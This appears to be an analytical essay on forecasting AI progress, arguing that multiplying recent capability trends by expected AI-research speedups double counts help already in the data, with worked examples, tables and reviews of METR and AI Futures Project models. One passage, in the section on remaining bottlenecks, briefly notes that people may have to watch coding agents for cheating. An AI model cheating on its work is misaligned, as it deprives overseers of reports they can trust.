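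The trend could still contain both a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, the later slope would be about 25, so roughly 4 of the 29 points in the fitted trend would come from the jump. dprkay expected the slope to have steepened because Anthropic was using Mythos for its own research. If that is the cause, the increase in slope would be due to AI help.

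### Compute, hiring and human research

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It had data on the compute used for each kind of training, so it could judge this much better than other outsiders could. Its finding counts against the idea that Anthropic's index scores are rising faster simply because its training compute is growing faster. It is weaker evidence against nostalgebraist's reading, because a company can move more of its compute to reinforcement learning while the total grows at the usual rate.

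It also leaves open how much the compute that researchers use for experiments contributed. Tadepalli argued that this compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, some of the progress that staff attribute to better AI tools came from having more chips to test ideas on. The effects of tools and compute are hard to separate because each makes the other more useful. One researcher METR interviewed said that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone. With AI they now try far more, which they can do only if they have the compute to run them. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup.

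OpenAI published data on its own research in November 2026. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that these data should lower confidence in METR's conclusions. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of coding tools by about 900% since July, on Grendel1209's reading, and lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. Grendel1209 reasons that if AI were nearly doubling progress at Anthropic, a competitor whose models aren't far behind should also show a large effect.

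This is decent evidence that progress grows much more slowly than code output. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because researchers with better tools might choose more ambitious experiments instead of running more of them, and the two companies may have different amounts of compute available for each researcher. Anthropic's code output per engineer also rose eightfold, and outsiders can't see whether its researchers are running more experiments as a result.

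A similar argument concerns OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. METR analysed an acceleration in this measure in late November. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers an explanation based on human work. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the bend in METR's graph falls at about that time. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas its researchers had accumulated, and used computing power it had not yet put to work. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

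A backlog of this kind makes a trend hard to extrapolate. The years of failed scaling make the old slope too shallow, and the release of stored-up ideas makes the new slope too steep. The ratio of the new slope to the old then looks like a large speedup, even if researchers made discoveries at a steady rate throughout.

### What a trend break can't identify

These readings can all fit the same scores because the observed pace is the underlying pace times $m$. A doubling of the observed pace could come from a doubling of either factor or from a combination of the two. Better curve-fitting can't separate them. Epoch AI compared several shapes, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with one break, and smooth curves that accelerate. Such a comparison can show whether progress sped up and roughly when, but a break in late 2025 would look the same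 whether coding agents or reinforcement learning had caused it.

The timing is also weak evidence about whether coding agents sped up research. Anthropic's agents and models improved at about the same time, but they would have done so whether or not the agents helped, because a better model is also a better coding agent.

The forecast still depends heavily on which reading is chosen. The next table shows the pace each reading implies if AI help later makes progress three times as fast as it would be without AI. In the reading where AI help explains little of the break, $m$ is 1.15, close to the lowest estimate for spring 2026. The shortcut of multiplying the measured 29 points by 3 gives 87 points under every reading.

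| Reading of the break | Slope to extend | $m$ in that slope | Pace when $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly AI help, as METR guesses | 29 | 1.8 | 48 |
| Reasoning training, arriving late | 29 | 1.15 | 76 |
| A jump, then faster research with AI | 25 | 1.75 | 43 |
| A jump and nothing else | 15 | 1.15 | 39 |

METR's evidence from unreleased models counts against the last row. Of the other three, nostalgebraist's reading leaves room for by far the largest added AI speedup, because it treats almost all of the fast new slope as progress that would have happened without AI help. But that pace might not last, because reinforcement learning's share of compute can't keep growing indefinitely.

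The same reading also gives a forecaster less reason to expect $m$ to reach 3 at all. If AI help has so far raised the pace by only 15%, a tripled pace is a distant prospect, and most of the evidence for rapid growth in AI help disappears. If METR is right, $m$ is already most of the way to 2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A forecaster can't consistently combine the low $m_{\text{base}}$ from nostalgebraist's reading with the fast growth in AI help from METR's, because the two readings explain the same break differently.

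## Does most of the help arrive only above a capability threshold?

There is probably no sharp threshold, but a gain that keeps doubling looks much like one because it is too small to notice for years and then becomes large within a year or two. A forecaster can therefore expect a big speedup even if AI barely sped up research in the past, but still has to divide that speedup by the speedup already in the trend.

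People who add a speedup to a trend can reply to the double-counting objection that the speedup stays small while AI can do only part of a researcher's job, because people have to do the rest at their old speed. It rises quickly once AI can do nearly all of the work. All the past data come from before that point, so we can learn little from them about what happens after it.

### The work left for people

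The reply rests on Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{1 - f + f/s}$$

Suppose a project needs 100 hours and $s$ is 10. If AI helps with half of the work, that half takes 5 hours and the other half still takes 50, so the project goes 1.8 times as fast. If AI helps with 90% of the work, the project takes 19 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast. At 99%, it takes 10.9 hours, or 9.2 times as fast. Going from 90% to 99% adds more speed than going from 0% to 75%.

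The rise comes later and is steeper if AI is very fast at what it can do:

| Share of work AI speeds up | Speedup, $s = 10$ | Speedup, $s = 100$ | Speedup, $s = 10$, workers free to shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.8x |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 3.2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 7.9x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 9.8x |

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. In the last column, workers can shift toward the tasks AI has sped up, and the overall speedup is $s^f$, the Cobb-Douglas formula from earlier. More of the help then arrives early, and the threshold mostly disappears. The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output shows that researchers shift to some extent, but the extra work may be worth less. A commenter on Kwa's post about those figures described testing more product ideas at lower cost, but finding good ones about as often as before. Actual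 research probably falls between the fixed mix and the fully flexible one.

Compute limits flatten the curve further. With compute fixed and algorithms supplying half of all progress, Greenblatt's formula gives overall speedups of only 1.2, 1.7 and 2.2 for labour uplifts of 1.8, 5.3 and 9.2. Cotra's simpler model gives a similar result, with a labour uplift of roughly 4 to 9 needed to double the overall pace. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because several months of faster progress use up the easier ideas. If so, the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, and a company that crosses a threshold can fall back below it.

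Compute is less of a limit for two reasons. First, a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to the past trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Second, progress at Anthropic has sped up without faster growth in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute caps the speedup at several times today's pace, but nobody has been able to test this yet.

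### A gain that keeps doubling

If there were a true threshold, a forecaster couldn't use past gains to predict when the large gains will come. The method the AI Futures Project introduced in August 2026 assumes that past gains do predict later ones. It tracks *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumes that the gain, (uplift − 1), grows exponentially.

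*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's median guesses: an uplift of 2x at the time, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, so the remaining time is

$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which leads to May 2028. The exact requirement matters less than one might expect. The project's full model puts the milestone at a median of 32x, and using that figure adds less than four months.

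On the same curve, twelve months is 2.4 doublings, so a year earlier the gain was $2^{-2.4}$, or about 0.19. The last column of the next table converts coding uplift to an overall pace. It assumes that coding took half of researchers' time, that they can shift their time freely, and that AI speeds up nothing else.

| Date | Coding uplift | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 1.01x | 1.00x |
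| August 2024 | 1.04x | 1.00x |
| August 2025 | 1.19x | 1.02x |
| August 2026 | 2x | 1.10x |
| August 2027 | 6.3x | 1.33x |
| May 2028 | 20x | 1.64x |

If the gain from AI assistance doubled every five months, an observer in August 2024 would have found no effect on the pace of progress, and even in August 2025 the effect would have been far too small to detect in METR's data. By 2027 the effect would be obvious, and the observer might well conclude that AI had crossed a threshold in 2026, even though the gain had been growing at the same rate throughout.

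Smooth growth and Amdahl's law can even be the same process. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, the speedup is $1/(1-f)$ and the gain is

$$\text{speedup} - 1 = \frac{f}{1 - f}$$

If $f$, the share of coding work that AI does, follows a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, then $f/(1-f)$ grows exactly exponentially. Many new technologies follow this S-shaped curve as they spread. A coding uplift of 1.04x corresponds to AI doing 4% of the work, 2x to half of it, and 20x to 95%.

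The AI Futures Project also uses a logistic curve in its full model, but the curve would level off above 100%. A ceiling of exactly 100% would mean that people always remain better at some important coding tasks, which the forecasters find unrealistic. With a higher ceiling, AI takes over the last task at a definite date, and the gain grows faster than exponentially as that date approaches. For example, with a ceiling of 110% and the same starting uplift of 2x and doubling time of 5 months, the uplift reaches 20x after 16 months, compared with 21 months under a 100% ceiling. No work remains for people after about 20 months. The project's model therefore has something like a threshold, but it lies well above the levels of help in the past data.

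The doubling time is the weakest of Kokotajlo's inputs. The rise from 1.25x to 4x in Anthropic's staff surveys would mean the gain doubled every two months. The 4x came with Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. Exaggeration doesn't affect this result if staff always overstate the gain by the same factor. However, the 1.25x came from people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, so the two surveys didn't cover the same kind of staff. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

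### From May to November 2026

Lifland and colleagues assumed multipliers of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November 2026, which allow a rough test. The gain above 1 grew 3.5-fold in those six months, from 0.2 to 0.7, a doubling time of a little over three months.

This is much faster than the August method implied. On Kokotajlo's curve, coding uplift reaches about 2.5x in November, which the table converts to an overall pace of 1.14. In Kokotajlo's full model, the most aggressive of the group's, a multiplier of 1.7 or more by then had less than a 4% chance. The table's value is below 1.7 even for a 20x coding uplift, so if 1.7 is right, either coding had already sped up more than 20-fold or AI was helping a lot with the rest of research.

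Someone who believes in a threshold could take this as confirmation. Extending the curve through the two figures back to November 2025 gives 1.06, so a steep rise in 2026 is compatible with the single-digit percentage help of earlier years. Lifland and colleagues also infer that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently multiplied research uplift by a larger factor than before. If that factor keeps rising, they project a superhuman AI researcher in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago. A plain exponential fitted to staff's self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. Davidson was also surprised by how much research labour Anthropic seemed to gain from about two years of progress on the index.

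But an exponential fits any two points, and both of these are uncertain. The estimates for spring 2026 in the earlier table range from 1.14 to 1.57. With 1.7 in November, they imply doubling times from 2.6 to 20 months. If AI's contribution in November was only 1.23, the value for METR's low case, it hardly grew after May.

Anthropic's estimate fits the curve badly. The curve gives about 1.37 for August, but the private version of the company's risk report had a central estimate just below 2 that month. Brinsa notes that the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Even so, the gap suggests that the May figure might be too low, in which case the help started earlier and grew more slowly.

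A third measurement would be more informative. If the gain keeps doubling every 3.3 months, the multiplier should be about 2.3 in February 2027 and 3.4 in May. Much lower values would suggest that compute or some other bottleneck had begun to limit the gain, or that the 1.7 figure was wrong.

### Choosing the threshold in advance

The reply works only if the threshold lies beyond the base period, and there should be a reason to place it there besides the lack of a speedup so far. The best reason is that people still do work that AI can't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that people still set the company's research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system. Coding agents were also unreliable at much of the remaining work. According to OpenAI's figures from November, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace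 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

These success rates aren't values of $f$, because a researcher who can't tell in advance which half of the tasks will fail has to check all of them. Success on half of the tasks can therefore save much less than half of the time. The saving jumps when agents become reliable enough that researchers can stop checking their work, which is a second mechanism, besides Amdahl's law, that supports the reply.

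The threshold need not be full automation. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. Amdahl's law supports METR, since automating 90% of the work already gives a fivefold labour uplift with $s = 10$. If METR is right about Anthropic, the steep part of the rise began in 2026, and any trend that runs through that year already includes some of it.

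A forecaster who sets the threshold at a one-year time horizon also has to specify whether that means benchmark tasks or a company's own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

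Without such details, a forecaster can defend any forecast by changing the threshold. If research hasn't sped up by the expected date, the forecaster can conclude that the threshold was higher. Forecasters can also lower it. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That may have been sensible, but nobody can test a requirement that changes with each impressive model.

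Coding uplift is a better measure in this respect, because the forecasters have a clearer idea of what uplift the milestone implies than of what time horizon it requires. But a reader of the August update objected that speeding up human programmers, by however much, doesn't show that a company could do without them. If AI gets nothing done without a person, a company whose programmers produce 20 times as much still depends on them. On this view, evidence that AI finishes projects by itself should count for more than evidence of uplift.

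A forecaster could make the reply testable by attaching a multiplier and a deadline to a milestone that someone else has defined. For example, OpenAI has announced the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A forecaster might predict that within six months of such a system being built, overall progress will be at least three times as fast as it would be without AI. If OpenAI built the system and progress stayed at 1.5 times the pace without AI, that would be evidence against the threshold, not just a reason to expect it later.

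### Bottlenecks that may remain

Sceptics doubt that speedups will rise steeply as AI takes over more tasks, because the remaining tasks may become the new limit. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which developers using coding agents produced more code but no more finished software because human review absorbed the efficiency gains. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, considers it plausible that AI's "epistemics and alignment" will hold back the Automated Coder. If people can't trust an agent's judgement, or have to watch for cheating, greater technical skill saves them less time. But Halstead also reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas, on tasks with checkable answers.

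Tadepalli thinks the rise has been much smaller than METR's assessment implies. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Under Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of compute slows algorithmic progress by about 15%, which a labour uplift of about 1.3 would offset. Tadepalli converts this to an overall speedup of 1.10 to 1.12.

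This is good evidence against a sevenfold uplift at OpenAI, and it is probably harder to exaggerate when choosing between AI and colleagues than when estimating a multiple. But the comparison is with GPT-5.2, not with research without AI. If AI was already making progress 1.14 times as fast in late 2025, as one of the earlier estimates implied, the total speedup over research without AI would be about 1.27. For a forecaster whose trend ends with GPT-5.2, 1.10 to 1.12 is still close to the right number to add, because it excludes the help that had arrived by then.

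Even if AI research has a real threshold, crossing it might not have the results forecasters expect. Tadepalli points out that many people with longer timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but expect a shortage of data from other fields to slow progress from there to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. METR's assessment has no bearing on that later progress.

### Past help still has to come out

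Suppose the reply is entirely right. A trend doubles every four months, AI help made progress 1.25 times as fast during the base period, and the milestone is eight doublings away. The multiplier stays at 1.25 for the first four doublings, then jumps to 5 when AI crosses a capability threshold.

Without AI, each doubling would take five months. With AI, the first four take four months each, as they did in the past, and the last four take one month each, for a total of 20 months. A forecaster who applies the multipliers directly to the measured trend gets 3.2 months for each of the first four doublings and 0.8 for each of the last four, for a total of 16 months. Most of the error arises before the threshold, where the forecaster speeds up the trend even though the amount of AI help hasn't changed.

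If the forecaster leaves the trend alone up to the threshold and double counts only after it, the total is 19.2 months. The error is less than a month because the last doublings take so little time. This small error depends on the threshold still being ahead. If the multiplier had already reached 1.7 in the base period, a doubling after the jump to 5 would take 1.36 months, but double counting would still give 0.8 months.

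The reply therefore supports a high $m_{\text{future}}$, but it can't establish that $m_{\text{base}}$ is 1.

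## How can a forecast count the speedup once?

A forecast counts AI help once if the trend and the speedup have the same baseline. Four sound methods achieve this, and they give the same date when their assumptions hold. With real data, the assumptions hold only roughly, so forecasters who avoid double counting can still disagree by months or years.

### A double count inside a conversion

The AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with the AI Futures Model, which does not multiply a measured trend by a speedup but still counted some AI help twice.

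The model simulates a leading AI company whose compute and staff grow, and whose AI takes over more and more of the research. The company reaches a milestone when its effective compute rises to the level the milestone requires. Nobody could observe the level an Automated Coder requires, so the forecasters inferred it from METR's time horizons.

They first simulated a "human-only" company, in which AI doesn't help with research. They compared its effective compute with METR's trend to work out how much effective compute it takes to double the time horizon. They then extended that relationship to find the effective compute at which the horizon would be long enough for an Automated Coder. Finally, they simulated the company with AI help and recorded when it reached that level.

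Converting dates into effective compute is a good idea, because AI help doesn't change how much effective compute a model needs to reach a longer time horizon. The mistake was to match the time horizons of models built with AI help to the effective compute of a company without that help.

In this hypothetical example, a company's models receive scores on a capability index. AI help was negligible in 2023 and 2024 but made progress 1.5 times as fast in 2025 and 2026. The milestone is a score of 180.

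| Start of year | Score | Effective compute if AI had never helped | Actual effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 2025 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 2026 | 135 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| 2027 | 150 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

In the actual figures, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points, both before and after AI began to help. The milestone is 30 points away, so the company needs three more tenfold increases. It currently achieves 1.5 a year, so it will reach the milestone in 24 months if AI help stays at its current level.

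Now suppose a forecaster fits the 2025 and 2026 scores to the company's progress without AI help. In that case, effective compute rises only a hundredfold while the score rises 30 points, so each tenfold increase seems to add 15 points, and the milestone seems to need only two more. When the forecaster then simulates the company with AI help, it still achieves 1.5 tenfold increases a year and reaches the milestone after 16 months. Multiplying the measured 15 points a year by another 1.5 gives the same wrong answer.

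The forecasters corrected this in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists the fix among minor code changes and does not separately estimate its effect on the dates. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier in that update, so the other changes must have outweighed any delay from the fix.

The correction would probably have caused only a small delay. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, about 27 months away, according to the AI Futures Project. If AI help had made progress 1.1 times as fast while researchers built the models behind the trend, the correction would have added less than three months. If it had made progress 1.7 times as fast, the model would have required 41% fewer doublings of effective compute than it should have. The same assumption, with no change to the code, would therefore have gone from causing little error in December 2025 to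 causing a serious one within a year.

The August update added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, one based on coding uplift and one on company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that these and the time-horizon method "gave basically the same answer, independently". The three methods rest on separate guesses, but they all feed into the same simulation of AI-assisted progress. A wrong baseline in that simulation could shift all three dates in the same direction, so their agreement does little to rule out double counting.

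### Four methods for one company

A forecaster can count the speedup once by dividing the past rate of progress by the AI help it already includes. The invented company's scores rise by 15 points a year in 2025 and 2026, when AI help speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, so without that help they would rise by 10 points a year. Multiplying those 10 points by the help expected in future gives the future pace, which the forecaster can use to predict when the company will reach 180. The method requires an estimate of AI help for the same years as the trend, and it assumes every other cause of progress will continue as before.

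The forecaster can also fit the trend to 2023 and 2024, before AI help mattered. That slope is also 10 points a year, and the forecaster can apply the full multiplier to it without estimating past help. The main risk is that the early trend is out of date, because it leaves out gains from any better training method the company has found since.

The forecaster can also simulate the company with and without AI help, as the AI Futures Model does, but match the company's scores to the effective compute it actually had. The simulation calculates how much AI helps at each level of capability, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one multiplier for the whole period. This requires more assumptions, including a rule for how much more AI helps as models improve.

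The simplest method is to extend the recent trend of 15 points a year and add nothing. Those 15 points already include the AI speedup of 1.5, so the forecaster doesn't need to estimate it. The method assumes that the speedup will stay at that level, or that it will keep growing as before if it was growing during the base period. AI tools can still improve under this assumption because, as Cotra argued, labour uplift may have to keep growing just to maintain a faster pace.

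The table shows how many months each method predicts. In the last column, AI help made progress only 1.2 times as fast in 2025 and 2026, and a lasting improvement in training supplied the remaining factor of 1.25.

| Method | Help stays at 1.5 | Help rises from 1.5 to 3 | Help rises from 1.2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by past help | 24 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Fit to 2023 and 2024 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Simulate both paths | 24 | 12 | 9.6 |
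| Extend 2025 and 2026, add nothing | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Double count | 16 | 8 | 8 |

All four methods agree if help stays at 1.5. If it doubles at the start of 2027, three of them still agree, but extending the recent trend gives a date a year too late because that method can't include new help.

In the last column, the early fit is 2.4 months too slow because it leaves out the better training method. But if the gains from that method had already run out by 2027, the early fit's 12 months would be correct, and dividing by past help would give an estimate that is too fast. When the two estimates differ, the forecaster can infer that something other than AI help has changed the pace, but not whether the change will last.

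The simulation is more useful when AI help grows as the score rises. Suppose help is 1.5 at a score of 150 and the gain above 1 doubles with every 10 points. Help is then 2 at a score of 160, 3 at 170 and 5 at 180. The company takes about seven months to gain the first 10 points, five months for the next 10 and a little over three for the last 10, or 15 months in total.

To get the same answer by division, a forecaster would need an average multiplier of about 2.4. The midpoint between 1.5 and 5 is 3.25, which gives 11 months, four months too early, even though the forecaster has counted nothing twice. The midpoint is too high because the company spends most of its time at the lower levels of help.

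### The same methods on METR's trend

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year. The doubling time had been about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Suppose a milestone is eight doublings away and AI help will make progress twice as fast as it would be without AI.

A forecaster who uses the long-run trend can treat past AI help as negligible and apply the full multiplier of 2, which gives 28 months. A forecaster who uses the 2025 trend should first divide out the AI speedup already in it. If that speedup was a factor of 1.1, the forecast is 20 months, compared with 18 if the forecaster skips this step.

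Double counting moves this date by about two months, compared with eight for the choice of base period. A 1.1-fold speedup from AI assistance explains only a small part of the difference between 210 and 135 days. The rest presumably came from other causes, such as the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, and the forecaster must judge whether they will continue.

Kokotajlo faced this decision in December 2025. The AI Futures Model gave a median of 2029 for the Automated Coder with his superexponential trend, and 2034 with an exponential one. With a four-month doubling time, which matched the recent pace, the exponential trend gave 2030. Kokotajlo expected that pace to fade, but he adopted the four-month figure in April after new models continued the fast trend.

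### A model with present help built in

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids double counting in its basic equation. Kwa designed the model as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Dividing its equation for software progress by the current level of software gives the growth rate

$$\frac{S'}{S} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{-\beta}$$

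$S$ is the efficiency of algorithms, $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is compute and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much labour and compute contribute, while $\beta$ sets how quickly further improvements get harder. The labour uplift is again $1/(1-f)$, because AI does its share almost instantly.

Kwa assumed that in January 2026 algorithms were improving fivefold a year and AI could do 25–50% of research tasks. Since both assumptions go into the same equation, the fivefold growth already includes the labour uplift of 1.33 to 2 that AI provided then. Only additional uplift can speed up progress in the model.

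Suppose AI goes from doing 40% of tasks to doing 90%. The labour uplift rises from 1.67 to 10, a sixfold increase. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, software progress speeds up by a factor of $6^{0.2}$, or 1.43, if nothing else changes. A forecaster who applied the full tenfold uplift to the measured pace would get 1.58, which is 11% too high.

A higher estimate of present help leaves less speedup to add, but in this model it also means that AI is closer to the milestone, because the milestone is itself a level of automation. If effective compute kept growing at its January 2026 pace, and automation responded to it at a rate in the middle of Kwa's range, AI would take about 6.3 years to go from automating 25% of tasks to 99%, and 5.1 years if it started from 50%.

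In the invented company, by contrast, the milestone is a fixed number of points away, so finding that the trend already includes more AI help can only make the forecast date later. The same finding can make the date earlier when forecasters define the milestone by how much AI helps. Kwa found that the starting level of automation made only a modest difference overall, and that how quickly automation responds to better models and how quickly improvements get harder mattered much more.

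The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa assumed that AI would never automate the last few tasks and that time horizons wouldn't grow superexponentially. Both assumptions make the forecast later. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing research directions.

Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but thought this probably wasn't feasible because AI had automated so little research before 2025. The equation protects against double counting, but without such a test it can't show that the assumed growth in AI help is realistic.

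### From 2027 to 2031 and back

Forecasts that handle past help correctly still depend heavily on future help. With median inputs and a superexponential trend, the AI 2027 time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
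|---|---|
| Less effect from AI help before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The two years in the first row arise because the new model accounts for ideas getting harder to find and because the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI would help on the way to the superhuman coder. Half of that reduction came from fixing the interpolation bug in the old code, and half from a less optimistic view of how AI's help would grow.

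By comparison, the double counting in the AI 2027 model moved the date by about a month. Assumptions about the time-horizon trend can matter more than assumptions about AI help. Kwa found that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which sets whether successive doublings get easier, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Less than a year later, the forecasters had returned to 2027, now for a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast it, given their estimate of 1.7 for AI help at Anthropic.

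One method extends recent progress in AI's research taste without adding a further speedup. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the inputs. Another does the same with the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation and gives late 2027. The exponential fit to staff's self-reported uplift gives mid-2028.

These three methods can't double count AI help, because they add none to the trends they extend. Their forecast dates still differ by up to a year, and all three could be too late if AI help keeps growing faster than it did in the recent past.

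Lifland and colleagues also ran the full AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI help reached 1.7 by November 2026. In those futures, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, five to seven months earlier than the research-taste method gives. Further speedups don't explain the whole gap, because AI in the median future that passed the filter already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026, and the simple extrapolation usually starts from a lower level.

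The February date also comes from an unusual set of futures. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than 4% of futures pass the filter. Those futures reached 1.7 because their inputs happened to produce fast automation, and the same inputs keep progress fast afterwards. If Anthropic's speedup is counted as AI help but had another cause, such as the extra experiment compute that Tadepalli emphasises, the filter selects the wrong futures.

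Adding a second test, that AI help was 1.2 in May, makes the forecast later because futures that pass both tests typically have slower growth in AI help than those that pass only the November test. The result therefore depends on the forecaster's estimate of AI help in spring 2026. A forecaster needs the same estimate to correct a trend that includes those months.

Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their August model had been so wrong, but reached no strong conclusions. They called a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

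Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also thought some forecasters had reacted too strongly to METR's assessment, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months. Forecasters who had already shortened their timelines because of those descriptions should shorten them less when METR confirms the pace, or they count the same evidence twice.

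The group's comparisons with its own AI 2027 scenario also changed quickly. In August, the forecasters estimated that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Adjusting the scenario's timeline in this way requires no added speedup, because the scenario already includes one. Research uplift was among the measures furthest behind the scenario, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By November, they put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

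### Checks for any forecast

- **Hold AI help at its present level.** The forecast should then begin at the measured pace. For the invented company, double counting turns 15 points a year into 22.5. This test works even when there is too little history for a backcast.
- **Look up when the models in the trend came out.** If the trend ends in 2025, ignoring past help causes only a small error. If it runs well into 2026, the forecaster needs an estimate of the help in it.
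- **Find out what a multiplier of 1 means.** It could mean research without AI, research with the tools of 2024 or research with today's tools. The trend has to start from the same baseline.
- **Check what the multiplier speeds up.** A tenfold labour uplift may only double the overall pace of progress.
- **Look for one acceleration in several places.** A forecaster may have used the same recent speedup to justify a shorter doubling time, a superexponential curve and a larger multiplier.
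- **Compare an early trend with a recent one.** If AI help can't explain the difference in pace, find out what else changed and whether the forecaster has a reason to expect it to last.
- **Check the growth of compute and staff.** If either slows down, some of the new AI help will only replace what the company has lost.
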